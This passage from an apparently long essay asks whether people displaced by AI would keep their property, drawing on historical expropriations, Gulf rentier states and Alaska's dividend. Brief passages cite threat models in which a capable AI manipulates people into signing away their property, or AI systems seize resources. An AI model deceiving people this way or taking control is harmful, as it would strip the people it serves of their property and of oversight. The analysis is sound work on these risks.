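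Outsiders may also be able to raise the cost of a seizure by resisting it. Trammell and Patel suggest that a group can have power because production depends on it or because it can disrupt production. Full automation removes the first kind of power but not necessarily the second. If the outsiders could destroy 5% of the owners' wealth, a seizure would cost the owners another 475. With d at 1%, the total cost would be 570, more than the prize.

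Salib and Goldstein mention a drastic version of this, a system that would automatically destroy resources valuable to AI if a takeover occurred. Filan noted that the strong have more to lose as their property becomes more valuable, though they may also guard it better. Threats of sabotage also give the owners a reason to disarm the outsiders while they still can.

The test assumes that people who seize property act on calculation, but they often act out of hatred or ideology. Assadi treats several historical seizures as irrational and therefore as weak evidence about what a rational AI would do. That is reasonable for AI systems without such motives, but human owners may well have them.

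### Losing property slowly

Owners who would never risk an open seizure might still take the outsiders' property a little at a time. Suppose the outsiders own 500 units and spend everything those units earn. If taxes or inflation take 3% of what remains each year, half is gone after about 23 years and 109 units are left after 50. Taking the first year's 15 units benefits the owners if it lowers their own wealth by less than about 0.16%. Governments change taxes all the time without causing a panic, so the owners' loss could easily be smaller.

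Inflation mostly hurts people who hold cash or receive fixed payments, and does much less harm to people who own factories. Changes to company law can also hurt some owners much more than others. If outsiders own 5% of a company and a new law lets it double its shares by issuing new ones to insiders for almost nothing, the outsiders' stake can fall to 2.5% without anyone taking their shares.

Assadi's focal point is much better at preventing open theft than this kind of loss. Assadi notes that property law has varied widely between societies and that property is extremely secure in the high-tax Nordic countries. People can therefore agree that property should be secure and still disagree about how heavily to tax it. In the interview, Assadi accepted that partial expropriation can be economically rational.

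Salib and Goldstein consider whether governments might tax AI systems so heavily that the systems' property rights became worthless. They point out that foreign companies and immigrants often cannot vote but rarely face such taxes, because the host country would lose the benefits of doing business with them. Outsiders who live on savings and have no work to offer could not count on this protection.

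They would be even less secure if the 500 units were state payments. The owners could take those payments just by persuading parliament to stop raising them with prices. If the outsiders owned 100 units and received the other 400 as payments, Assadi's argument would protect at most the 100.

People can also lose property by agreeing to give it up. *On owning galaxies* warns that a very capable AI could find a way to make people sign everything over in a legally binding contract. Courts can cancel a contract obtained by fraud, but only if someone can recognize the fraud and prove it.

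A slow loss is not always a wrong. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* imagines benevolent AI systems that let the wealthy enjoy their status for a generation or two, so that they do not feel "robbed", while property gradually stops mattering. The rich would lose their advantage in this outcome, which the essay is not optimistic about. A tax that the outsiders voted for, and that pays for their own hospitals, is ordinary government. A tax is more worrying if the outsiders had no say in it, cannot repeal it and get little in return. An assessor who looks only for confiscations would miss this loss, so they should also check every few years how much the outsiders' property can still buy after tax.

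## What happened to rich groups that lost political power

Many groups have remained rich after losing the power to defend their property, and what happened to them is some evidence of how often the powerful leave such groups alone. That evidence can mislead, because people remember seizures better than survivals. Suppose 100 rich groups lost power and 20 of them then lost their property. If 18 of those seizures became famous but only 8 of the 80 survivals did, someone judging by the famous cases would put the risk of seizure at 69% (18 of 26) instead of 20%.

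A better method is to identify the groups that lost power before looking at what happened to their property. The table does this for eight cases. Not everyone in these groups was rich, and some of the groups had never ruled anyone. Jews in Germany, for example, lost equal protection of the law rather than political control.

| Group | How it lost power | What others took | Years until then | Stated reason |
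|---|---|---|---|---|
| English monasteries | Henry VIII became head of the Church, 1534 | Everything, 1536–1540 | 2–6 | Monks lived corruptly |
| Cherokee | No European ally remained after 1815 | Nearly all their eastern land, 1838 | 23 | A treaty that most Cherokee rejected |
| Japanese samurai | A new government took over, 1868 | Over 60% of stipend income, by 1876 | 8 | Their old duties had ended |
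| Jews in Germany | The Nazis took power, 1933 | Nearly everything, in stages | 0–10 | Jews supposedly threatened the nation |
| Indian princes | Their states merged into India, 1947–1949 | Guaranteed payments, 1971 | 22 | Equality among citizens |
| Ugandan Asians | British rule ended, 1962 | Nearly everything, 1972 | 10 | Alleged sabotage of the economy |
| British aristocracy | The House of Lords lost its veto over most laws, 1911 | No seizure, but heavy inheritance tax from 1920 | None | The cost of war |
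| Indian royal houses under the British | Conquest, 18th and 19th centuries | For some houses, no land until 1948 | Up to a century or more | None |

### The English monasteries

In 1535 England and Wales had 825 monasteries. *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2015) reports that monasteries, cathedrals and parish churches together owned about a third of the land. Henry VIII at first wanted only the taxes the Church had been paying to the pope, and he ordered a survey of Church income to find out how much he could collect. Between 1536 and 1540, Parliament transferred every monastery to the Crown. Many surrendered peacefully, and the Crown gave their monks and nuns pensions. Henry meant to keep the land and live off its income, but he soon sold it to pay for a war with France.

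The English land market grew after the monasteries lost their land, and in Devon the number of sales tripled within a few years. If seizures frightened other owners as much as Assadi expects, this one should have damaged the economy. Heldring and colleagues compared about 15,000 parishes and found that those with former monastic land later had more productive farms and more industry. They think this happened because the monasteries had been legally unable to sell their land, and because fewer of their tenants held perpetual leases at fixed rents. Comparing parishes with each other cannot detect harm to the whole country, but there was clearly no collapse like the one in Bolshevik Russia. Many of the buyers were bailiffs and stewards who had worked for the monasteries, and they now had a stake in the new arrangement.

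The Catholics who remained in England faced arbitrary seizures and higher taxes, and could not sit in Parliament. Heldring and colleagues cite case studies suggesting that this treatment discouraged Catholics from investing, and find that parishes with more Catholics industrialized less. Other differences between the parishes could explain part of this gap. Still, the insecurity seems to have hurt mainly the group the law singled out, which is what Assadi's critics would predict.

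### The samurai and Japan's moneylenders

Before 1868, Japan's feudal lords paid hereditary stipends to their samurai. The new imperial government took over the lords' domains in 1871 and had to pay the stipends itself, which took about a third of its revenue. In 1876 it replaced them with bonds worth between 5 and 14 years' pay. Nakamura calculates in *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)* that, counting earlier cuts, the recipients lost more than 60% of their original income. The government, most of whose leaders came from samurai families, reasoned that its obligation had lapsed when samurai stopped serving lords.

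Outcomes varied widely around the average. The 519 people with the largest stipends, most of them former lords, received bonds worth about 60,500 yen each, and the richest of them joined the country's top income group. More than 262,000 low-ranking samurai received about 415 yen each, which earned 8 sen a day in interest when a laborer earned 24 sen a day. The lords had secured good terms in 1869 by giving up their domains while the government was still weak, but their retainers had nothing similar to trade.

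The shogun's own retainers also lost less if they joined the new government early. The 340 who joined before it won the decisive battle in Edo, now Tokyo, eventually lost about 85% of their income on average. Among those who submitted later, the holders of the largest estates lost 97%. Large estate holders who stayed with the shogun's family lost more than 98%.

The government also had to decide which of the domains' debts to honor:

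- Foreigners had lent 4 million yen and got 3.45 million back in cash.
- Farmers had paid some of their taxes in advance, and the government let the domains repay them because it feared armed revolts.
- Japanese moneylenders lost about 80% of what the domains owed them, and big lenders in Osaka went bankrupt one after another.

This comparison is cleaner than most in history because one government handled all three kinds of claim at about the same time. It treated creditors best when they could cause trouble. However, the domains had often defaulted on moneylenders before, so those lenders' losses came partly from a risk they already faced.

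The samurai could also cause trouble. According to Samurai Archives, a history wiki, many scholars see the loss of stipends as the main cause of the samurai rebellions that followed. The rebels lost and did not get their stipends back.

### India's princes and a constitutional promise

When the rulers of India's princely states gave up their territories between 1947 and 1949, the government promised each of them a tax-free yearly payment called a privy purse. Geographic Insights (2021), a publication hosted by Harvard, gives the formula as 35% of the first 100,000 rupees of the state's yearly revenue, 10% of the next 400,000, and 7.5% of anything above that. The former ruler of a state with revenue of 1 million rupees would therefore receive 112,500 a year. All but six rulers had their payments capped at 1 million rupees.

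The promise looked secure because it was in the constitution. But in the 1967 elections several former rulers joined an opposition party, which defeated several candidates of the governing Congress party, and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi took up the abolition of the purses as a popular cause. A bill to abolish them failed in the upper house on September 5, 1970. The next day the president withdrew recognition from the rulers, and the payments stopped at once. Casemine, a legal database, reproduces one of the orders, to the ruler of Gwalior. The Supreme Court struck the orders down, so Gandhi's government amended the constitution in 1971. In its official reasons for *The Constitution (Twenty-sixth Amendment) Act, 1971*, the government described the princes' privileges as "unrelated to any current functions and social purposes".

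Some of the princes and their heirs sued, arguing that the state had agreed to pay the purses in exchange for their sovereignty. The Supreme Court of India ruled against them in *Raghunathrao Ganpatrao Etc. Etc. v. Union of India* (1993). One judge wrote that such a guarantee "can always be revoked" in the public interest. The constitution had also barred courts from enforcing the original agreements, so the princes' protection had always depended on Parliament not amending the constitution.

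The princes lost their payments but kept their palaces. The Nawab of Rampur's 1949 agreement, for example, left him full ownership of his private property, as the Supreme Court of India (2019) noted. In 1972 the government told the upper house that it would go on exempting one residence and the heirloom jewelry of each former ruler from wealth tax for life (Rajya Sabha, 1972). Payments are easier to take away than palaces because a government only has to stop making them, whereas it has to send people to seize a palace.

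### Persecuted minorities

President Thomas Jefferson's government encouraged the Cherokee to take up more intensive farming, expecting that they would need less land and could give up the rest without harm. Assadi thinks the policy worked well until President Andrew Jackson abandoned it. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land, but Georgia ignored the ruling and Jackson did not enforce it. In 1838 soldiers forced most of the Cherokee to move to what is now Oklahoma, and thousands died.

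Assadi blames Cherokee removal on racist ideology and the government's inability to keep settlers off Cherokee land. Assadi also argues that removal was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because it gave other tribes less reason to trust American promises, which made later wars worse. This may well be true, but it did little to protect the Cherokee. The harm came later and fell largely on other people, so settlers in Georgia who wanted land had no reason to care about a future war on the plains.

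In Germany the Nazi government forced Jews out of public service in 1933 and deprived them of equal citizenship in 1935. Meanwhile, pressure and boycotts led many Jewish owners to sell their businesses for much less than they were worth. In April 1938 the government ordered Jews with more than 5,000 Reichsmarks in assets to register all their property. After the pogrom that November it imposed a collective fine of a billion Reichsmarks on them, and from 1941 it took the property that deported Jews left behind. As in England in 1535, an official list of assets came shortly before the seizure. A new register that covers only one group's property is therefore a warning sign, even if the authorities say it is for taxation.

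Assadi regards the Holocaust as the product of an irrational ideology, but still uses the example of the Lutheran pastor Martin Niemöller to show why people might defend a group they don't belong to. Niemöller supported Hitler at first, then turned against him when the regime began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his congregation. But few Germans concluded that they would be next, and many bought Jewish property cheaply.

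In August 1972 Uganda's dictator, Idi Amin, gave the country's Asians 90 days to leave. They ran much of its trade and industry. Amin accused them of sabotaging the economy and gave most of their shops, factories and homes to soldiers and supporters. The economy then shrank badly, and later governments returned many of the properties. Assadi is right about the damage, but neither the prospect of it nor the Asians' usefulness stopped Amin, whose followers received the property while the whole country suffered the losses.

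### What happened to the British aristocracy

British records make it possible to check Barnett's claim that aristocrats could lose their dominance without becoming worse off. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who helped write the gradual disempowerment paper, said in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that English aristocrats mostly missed out on industrial wealth and ended up "a little bit poorer in absolute terms".

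*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues that existing owners can lose their share of wealth even if nobody seizes their property, because new industries create most new wealth and much of it goes to the people who build them. If existing owners as a group keep 99% of their share in each round of growth, that share halves after 69 rounds, but if they keep only 50%, it halves after one. The real figure is probably below 50%, according to the essay.

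*A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2024) uses probate records, which state how much people owned when they died, to study the wealth of hereditary peers. Bond and Morton found records for 3,074 of the 4,014 hereditary peers who died in that period. They adjusted the figures for inflation to see whether peers had become poorer, and separately for national income per person to see whether they had fallen behind.

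Historians had usually dated the aristocracy's decline to the 1870s, when cheap imported food began to lower farm prices. The price of farmland fell by almost two-thirds over the next few decades, but peers' wealth rose in real terms and kept pace with national income. Bond and Morton infer that many peers had already moved money out of land. They cannot confirm this because probate records do not list assets, but the figures are hard to reconcile with Duvenaud's view that the aristocracy mostly missed out.

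The losses came later, starting with peers who inherited their titles shortly after the First World War. The top rate of inheritance tax doubled to 40% in 1920 and reached 80% by 1950. *The British aristocracy*, a summary of this research in The Conversation, reports that peers' average wealth fell from over £20 million in today's money to about £5 million. That is a loss of three-quarters, much more than "a little bit". In an earlier paper, *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), Bond and Morton date the serious decline to the Second World War, because rich businessmen who had recently become peers masked the older families' losses until then. They also find that average wealth recovered from the 1980s, returning to its Victorian level in real terms but not relative to national income.

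Only the richest peers shared in that recovery, so the typical peer probably ended up poorer than a Victorian predecessor, as Duvenaud says. Even so, Bond and Morton find that in every decade the median peer who died was a millionaire in 2018 money. Barnett's claim holds for the average over the whole period, but not for a peer who inherited in 1925 and died in 1965.

Probate records overstate the loss because they omit trusts and gifts made during a person's life, both of which became more attractive as the tax rose. Bond and Morton cite an estimate that the richest 1% have hidden about 35% of their wealth at death since 1920. If peers hid that much, a recorded £5 million would mean a true fortune of £7.7 million. Peers evidently avoided a good deal of tax, since an estate that paid 80% on everything at two successive deaths would have kept only 4% of its value.

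The aristocracy's losses also differ from the seizures because the tax fell on the rich in general, including industrialists. The richest 1% of Britons owned about 70% of the country's wealth around 1900 and less than 20% in the early 1980s, and the peers' fortunes followed roughly the same path. Peers could still vote, sue and hire lawyers to set up trusts, and by 1988 the tax's top rate was back to 40%.

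Aristocrats had expected much worse. In *The Times* in 1919, the 9th Duke of Marlborough predicted that the new tax would make it impossible for the heirs of great landowners to carry on. The historian F. M. L. Thompson, in *English Landed Society in the Twentieth Century* (1990), notes that seventy years later the duke's grandson, the 11th Duke, still lived in Blenheim Palace. The estate had perhaps half its former land, but he was among the 200 richest people in Britain.

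One duke's case is weak evidence, and Bond and Morton complain that earlier historians relied too much on the great families, which left the most letters. Broader evidence also suggests that wealth persists. Clark and Cummins (2014) used rare surnames to follow English families from 1858 to 2012 and found that wealth was still correlated five generations apart. They estimate that a family with 100 times the average wealth would still have two to three times the average five generations later.

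### Conquerors who left some property alone

Assadi argues that even conquerors rarely took everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands under British rule until 1948, and neither the Mongols nor the Spanish conquistadors seized all the property of the people they defeated. Assadi's clearest example of a total seizure that benefited the conquerors is nineteenth-century Tasmania, where, in Assadi's account, the inhabitants had no authorities the Europeans could negotiate with.

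Assadi's claim has counterexamples. Heldring and colleagues describe how William the Conqueror dispossessed all but a handful of England's Anglo-Saxon nobles after 1066 and gave their land to followers from Normandy. The claim can also be true where the losers were ruined, because a conqueror who takes 80% of a people's property has not taken everything.

The Indian royal houses were also useful to the British. Many governed their own territories, and about fifty states kept troops. The Crown encouraged these troops as a reserve for its own forces, especially during the world wars, according to Geographic Insights. The houses' survival under British rule is therefore good evidence that the strong will tolerate rich subordinates who do something for them, but much weaker evidence that they will tolerate people who have nothing to offer.

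### What separates survival from seizure

The entries in this table are judgments, and historians could dispute several of them.

| Group | Could a law target it alone? | Was the state short of money? | Did a court or ally protect it? | Was it still useful to those in power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English monasteries | Yes | Yes | No | Little |
| Cherokee | Yes | No | A court tried | Little |
| Samurai | Yes | Yes | No | Little |
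| Jews in Germany | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Indian princes after 1949 | Yes | Not severely | A court, for about a year | Little |
| Ugandan Asians | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| British aristocracy | Yes, but the main tax covered all the rich | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Indian royal houses under the British | Yes | At times | No | Yes |

A group's fate depended more on whether the government used a rule that applied only to that group than on whether its members were easy to identify. British peers were all listed in a printed directory, but they paid the same taxes as every other rich family in the country, so they had plenty of allies when they wanted those taxes lowered. The rule used against the monks applied only to them, so no other group had the same reason to oppose it.

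A shortage of money seems to affect when a state takes wealth more than whom it takes it from. Britain after 1918 needed money at least as badly as Henry VIII did, but it raised taxes on all large estates. The Indian government needed the money less, but it still abolished the privy purses it paid to the princes.

Courts helped only when officials obeyed their rulings and politicians could not easily change the law. The Cherokee lost their land even though they had won their case. The princes also won in court, but they kept their payments only until the government had the votes to amend the constitution.

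Being useful protected the royal houses under the British, but it did not save the Ugandan Asians or Germany's Jews, because hatred and greed outweighed it. Similarly, the ability to cause trouble got Japan's farmers their money but did not help the samurai.

### How much eight cases can support

Four yes-or-no factors can combine in 16 ways, so eight cases are too few to tell which factor determined the outcome. The monasteries and the samurai, for instance, were both easy to target, unprotected and of little use to governments that needed money. Any one of those facts, or something else, might explain what happened to them.

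The list is also biased despite the method. Most of these groups are well known because their property was seized, while merchants who lost their seats on a small state's council but carried on trading get far less attention. Six seizures in eight cases is therefore not an estimate of the risk. To produce one, a researcher would have to list every propertied group that lost power in some region and period, including the obscure ones, and follow each for the same number of years. The cases do refute the claims that the rich always lose their property once they lose power and that fear of economic damage always protects them.

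Applying these cases to AI takes further care, because in most of them a government seized the wealth of a minority. With AI, the outsiders would be most of the population, and the owners would need other people's money much less than Henry VIII did. British aristocrats lost power to voters who lived under the same courts and tax laws as they did, but the owners of AI might not live under the same laws as the outsiders.

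A group's property is not necessarily safe just because it is still intact a decade after the group loses power. India's princes still received their payments ten years after giving up their states, and Uganda's Asians still owned their shops nine years after independence, but the princes later lost the payments and the Asians lost the shops.

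## Rich citizens with little political say: the Gulf monarchies

The citizens of Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait are the closest current example of people who are well provided for but have little influence. Their countries are rentier states, funded mainly by oil and gas instead of taxes on people's work. The economist Hazem Beblawi, who helped establish the idea in *The Rentier State* (1987), described an economy in which most income is rent paid by foreigners, few people help produce it, and the government receives it. The government then passes some of it on to citizens as jobs, subsidies and transfers. None of the three countries taxes wages, but the Emirates fit the description less well because Dubai has little oil and the country has taxed company profits since 2023.

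In *Position*, a paper proposing taxes on AI use, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) share Kulveit and colleagues' worry that a state funded by AI revenue would have as little reason as a rentier state to look after its citizens. The Gulf monarchies fit this prediction poorly, because they are rentier states that look after their citizens fairly well.

### Citizens and migrants

Kuwaiti citizens get health care, education, public-sector jobs, subsidized housing and utilities, interest-free marriage loans and monthly food rations, according to The National's *Kuwait’s mass citizenship revocations explained* (2025). Qatar and the Emirates offer similar benefits. The table gives rounded World Bank and United Nations estimates for 2023 and 2024.

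| | Citizens among residents | Output per resident | Life expectancy | Elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | About a tenth | Over $70,000 | About 82 | One, in 2021, for most of an advisory council; abolished in 2024 |
| UAE | About a tenth | About $50,000 | About 83 | Half of an advisory council, by voters whom the rulers select |
| Kuwait | About a third | Just over $30,000 | Over 80 | None since April 2024 |

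Murder is rare in all three countries. Their citizens' health is good but not outstanding for such rich people, and about a quarter of adults in Kuwait have diabetes.

These averages include all residents, so they do not show how citizens fare. Suppose a country has 10 citizens with incomes of 300 each and 90 migrants with incomes of 20 each. The average income is 48, less than a sixth of a citizen's income and more than twice a migrant's. An assessor who used this average would understate the citizens' incomes and miss the migrants' poverty.

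Most migrants have neither wealth nor political say. In Kuwait, they need their employer's approval to leave the country, and the interior ministry can deport them on grounds as vague as "public interest" with no right of appeal, according to Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Kuwait 2025*. Kuwait also has about 120,000 stateless residents, known as the Bidoon, many of whose families have lived there for generations.

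The migrants' situation counts against the view that people are safe as long as the economy needs them. Gulf economies depend much more on migrants' labor than on citizens', yet citizens receive far more. An employer can replace any single migrant, and the state can expel those who complain. The two groups are separated by citizenship, which the government controls.

### Why the rulers pay

Ruling families share oil wealth partly to preserve their legitimacy. Citizens see the oil as the nation's, and a family that kept all the proceeds would find it harder to justify its position. Rulers also fear unrest. In January 2011, days after protesters drove out Tunisia's president, Kuwait announced a gift of 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) to every citizen and free basic food for more than a year, officially to mark national anniversaries. Qatar had seen no serious protests when it raised civilian state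 employees' pay by 60% that September, so its rulers may have been buying goodwill in advance.

Kinship and small citizen populations also help. Marriage and long alliance tie the ruling families to many leading families and tribes. An oil income of $50 billion comes to $50,000 each for a million citizens, but only $1,000 each for 50 million.

These reasons would carry over unevenly to people whose labor AI has replaced:

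| Reason to pay | Would it hold after AI replaces people's labor? |
|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Perhaps, while those in power still care what the public thinks of them |
| Fear of unrest | Only until machines can do the work of police and soldiers |
| Kinship | Hardly, since a few dozen owners are related to very few of the outsiders |
| Small numbers | No, because nearly everyone is an outsider, but a much larger economy could make up for it |

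Gulf rulers still rely on citizens as officials, officers and supporters against rival relatives. The monarchies therefore show that a state can treat people well without needing their taxes, but not that it would do so if it didn't need them at all.

### Kuwait since 2024

Kuwaitis used to have more say than other Gulf citizens. Their elected parliament could question ministers and had to confirm each crown prince. In May 2024 the emir, Meshal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, dissolved a parliament that voters had chosen the month before and suspended parts of the constitution, including the article that forbade him to do so (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). His speech suggested that the suspension would last no more than four years. Under an accompanying order, constitutional amendments would then go to a referendum or to parliament. In 2025 courts sentenced several former members of parliament to between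 two and four years in prison on charges that included demanding an end to the suspension. In August 2026 the emir was still making law by decree.

Meanwhile the government was withdrawing people's citizenship, starting in March 2024 with eleven people, including the founder of an Islamist party. New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate*, the fullest account, reports 71,059 cases by April 15, 2026, or 4.6% of citizens, based on a count by the Newsroom Initiative, an independent group that tracks decrees in the official gazette. An anonymous Kuwaiti academic puts the number at 250,000 to 300,000 with dependents, which would be nearly one citizen in five, but this estimate is much less certain. In August 2025, the interior minister put the number at close to 50,000.

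The April count is still the latest total. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026) relied on it in September 2026 and noted that there were no official numbers. Kuwait has continued to revoke citizenship, from 2,192 people in June, at least 415 in October and another 33 on December 6, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Kuwait strips 415 more of citizenship as crackdown continues* (2026) reports that Gulf media named the billionaire Mahmoud Haidar among those who lost their citizenship in October. If they are right, his wealth did not protect his citizenship.

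Officials say they are correcting fraud, forgery and unauthorized dual nationality. The law also lets them act in the "supreme interests" of the state, and sometimes that is the only reason they give. Some records are false. In the 1960s and 1970s a member of the ruling family registered large numbers of Bedouins as original citizens to create a loyal bloc of voters. New Lines Magazine also describes a stateless shepherd who gave an official three sheep and received another applicant's identity.

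But New Lines Magazine finds that most of the people who lost their citizenship had acquired it legally. The largest group is women who gave up another nationality when they married Kuwaiti men. More than 31,000 of them lost their citizenship in about two months around the start of 2025. Others were children of Kuwaiti mothers and foreign fathers, or had received citizenship for exceptional service, including a well-known singer and an actor. The government has also used the power against critics. A decree in July 2026 stripped five exiled activists of their citizenship, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Authorities continue to use nationality as a political weapon against dissidents* (2026).

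### Partial reversals

People who lose their citizenship normally lose the benefits that come with it, but a 2024 law let the cabinet preserve some benefits if it judged this to be in the public interest. The cabinet used this power to let eligible women who had been naturalized through marriage draw their pensions (Arab Times, *Kuwait Grants Retirement to Women Affected by Citizenship Revocation*, 2025). Those who work for the government also kept their pay and leave, although supervisory posts remain reserved for Kuwaitis (Gulf News, *Kuwait approves full employment entitlements for female government workers stripped of citizenship*).

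These concessions matter a great deal to the women who receive them, but some women do not get them. New Lines Magazine interviewed a mother who had lived on a state allowance and, after losing her citizenship, did not know how she would pay her rent. The interior minister had said that women in her category would get their privileges back only if their security files were clean.

The government opened an online portal for appeals in May 2025. A cabinet committee reviews them in private and makes recommendations. The committee's head announced that it had by then received 5,148 grievances, according to Times Kuwait's *Grievance committee receives, to date, over 5,148 appeals on citizenship revocation cases*, but that figure does not show how many people regained their citizenship. Restored citizenship may not last, either. One man told New Lines Magazine of families who lost their citizenship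 in 2018, got it back in 2023 and then lost it again.

Kuwaiti courts cannot review decisions about nationality, because a decree-law of April 2026 defines them all as acts of sovereignty (KPMG, 2026). In August another decree barred naturalized citizens from voting or holding any representative office (text in Ajel News, *Kuwait issues decree amending nationality law*, 2026). A naturalized Kuwaiti can therefore keep a comfortable income but have no vote, even if parliament returns.

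A defender of the rising-tide argument can fairly say that most Kuwaitis kept their benefits when they lost their parliament. But the withdrawals of citizenship show a weakness in relying on the citizen population being small, because a ruler who finds citizens expensive can reduce their number. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Kuwait is tightening up on citizenship* interprets the campaign partly as a way to cut the number of people on welfare, though the emir's speeches focus on identity and ancestry. Suppose a government divides 1,000 units equally among 100 citizens, then expels 5 and divides the same sum among the other 95. Payments rise from 10 to about 10.5 units per citizen. Measuring only payments per citizen would show an improvement, so an assessor should track everyone who was a citizen at the start.

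The campaign also paused when the war with Iran began in February 2026 and missiles and drones threatened the country. It resumed within days of the ceasefire. The timing suggests that the government was more careful with its people when it needed them to be united, although officials may have just been busy with the war.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska also shares oil money with its residents, but they elect the government that pays them. A 1976 amendment to the state's constitution set up the Permanent Fund, which receives at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties. Politicians may spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. Since 1982 the state has paid a yearly dividend to nearly every resident, including children.

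State law contains a formula for the dividend. The government adds up the fund's realized earnings over five years, takes 21% of the total and divides half of the result among eligible residents. If the earnings came to $20 billion, 21% would be $4.2 billion, and half of that, split among 640,000 people, would be about $3,280 each.

The formula did not protect the payments when oil prices collapsed and caused a large state budget deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money, so each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. A state senator and two former senators sued. Alaska's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that, despite the formula, the legislature had to approve the dividend each year like other spending, and the governor could veto it.

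Walker was trailing in the polls when he dropped his reelection campaign in 2018. Mike Dunleavy won after promising full dividends and repayment of what people had missed, but the legislature would not make the spending cuts needed to pay for them. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, less than a third of what the formula would have given. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, before adjusting for inflation.

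Democracy did not prevent Alaska's dividend cut, but it did affect how the state made it. Every eligible resident lost the same amount, the money went to public services they could use, and nobody lost their vote or their right to live in the state. An equal cut still hurts the poor most, because $1,000 is a much larger share of their income.

| What recipients can do about a cut | Alaska | Kuwait since 2024 | Qatar and the UAE |
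|---|---|---|---|
| Vote out the people responsible | Yes | No | No |
| Go to court | Yes, though they lost in 2017 | Not over citizenship | Little hope against a ruler's decision |
| Campaign in public | Yes | At the risk of prison | At the risk of prison |
| Ask for an exception | Through their representatives | Through the grievance committee | Through relatives, tribal leaders or an audience with the ruler |

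Kuwait's politics were more like Alaska's before 2024. When the government raised gasoline prices in 2016, members of parliament fought the increase, and the opposition made large gains in the early election that followed. Kuwaitis still receive benefits worth far more than Alaska's dividend, but a Kuwaiti who loses citizenship may lose a job, a home and a passport together, whereas an Alaskan risks losing part of one payment.

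The philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory implies that Gulf citizens lack freedom even when their rulers treat them well. In *Republicanism* (1997) he argues that anyone who can interfere in your choices at will dominates you, even if they never do it. A slave with a kind master is still a slave, and has to keep the master kind. One reply is that people need secure benefits, and that the source of the security matters less. Elected politicians halved Alaskans' dividend while Qatar's rulers went on paying, so someone who lived on such payments might sensibly choose Qatar. This reply is good wherever the security is real, but it does not answer Pettit's complaint about the ruler's power. Kuwait also shows how hard it is to recognize real security. Kuwaitis had been treated generously for decades when a new emir took over in December 2023, and the withdrawals of citizenship began within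 three months. Some of those who lost their citizenship now hope that the next emir will restore it.

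## How small states stay secure, and when they do not

Luxembourg has about a thousand soldiers and one of the highest average incomes in the world. Iceland has no army. A large country could occupy either within days, yet few of their people fear invasion. Barnett had countries like these in mind when asking why the strong do not regularly rob the weak if power decides everything.

The comparison suits the rising-tide argument because many small states have grown rich and stayed safe with almost no share of the world's military power. They have also done so without a world government that could protect them from attackers as police and courts protect a citizen's property.

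### When a partner's larger gain is dangerous

Scholars of international relations have long argued about whether governments should care how much they gain from cooperating, or how much they gain compared with their partners. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, takes the second view, which belongs to the school known as realism. Because no higher authority protects states from each other, a government has to worry that a partner who gains more from a deal will later use the extra strength against it. Grieco expresses this in a formula:

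U = V − k × (W − V)

U is what the deal is worth to a state, V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the gap between the two gains matters to the state. k is small between close allies and large between enemies.

In the running example, the outsiders gain 450 units and the owners gain 9,450, so the change is worth 450 − 9,000k to the outsiders. If k is zero, as the rising-tide argument assumes, they are 450 better off. But the gap is so wide that even slight distrust can outweigh their tenfold rise in income. The change is worth nothing to them if k is 0.05, and if k is 0.1, they are as badly off as if they had lost 450.

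Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, replies that this reasoning works for two states but is much weaker when there are more. Suppose ten similar countries compete, and a deal would give country A 3 units and country B 4. A would fall one unit behind B but move three units ahead of each of the other eight. If A refuses, B may make the same deal with another country, and A would then fall behind both. Snidal accepts that relative gains can still affect who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate. His argument would reassure the outsiders if AI had many competing owners, but not if the owners acted as one group.

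Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argues that governments' concern for relative gains comes from the constraints they face, not from a basic preference for being ahead. In his model, governments that care only about their own wealth cooperate when war costs too much to be worth fighting, and stop cooperating when the cost is low enough to make force worth using.

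In a simpler example with invented numbers, countries A and B each have 100 units of wealth, and a trade deal would give A another 10 and B another 30. If they fight, the winner takes everything the war has not destroyed, and each side's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its wealth. After the deal, B would have 130 units to A's 110 and would win a war about 58% of the time.

| Wealth that a war destroys | What B expects from attacking | What B does after the deal | What A can expect from the deal |
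|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 133 | Attacks | 95 |
| 20% | 112 | Stays at peace and keeps 130 | 110 |

Without the deal, the two sides are equal, neither gains by attacking, and A keeps its 100 units. A should therefore sign if war is expensive and refuse if it is cheap, even though it wants the same thing in both cases. After signing, A might pay B not to attack, but it would end up with 95 to 107 units, so the deal could still leave it with less than the 100 it would have kept by refusing, despite making it richer at first.

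This means the owners would become dangerous to the outsiders if they could use force with little loss to themselves, even if they grew no greedier or more hostile. Advanced AI could make this possible by replacing soldiers, whose deaths voters would mourn, with machines, or by disabling the other side's defenses before any fighting began. A gap in wealth does not have this effect by itself. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, but its nuclear weapons would make attacking it extremely dangerous.

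Trade may not help once force is that easy to use. The standard argument that rivals can learn to cooperate assumes that they will meet again and can punish each other for cheating. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post for politics students, points out that the argument fails if one side can eliminate the other, because the two would then not meet again. Salib and Goldstein's plan for peace through trade also depends on the two sides meeting again.

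### How often states have disappeared

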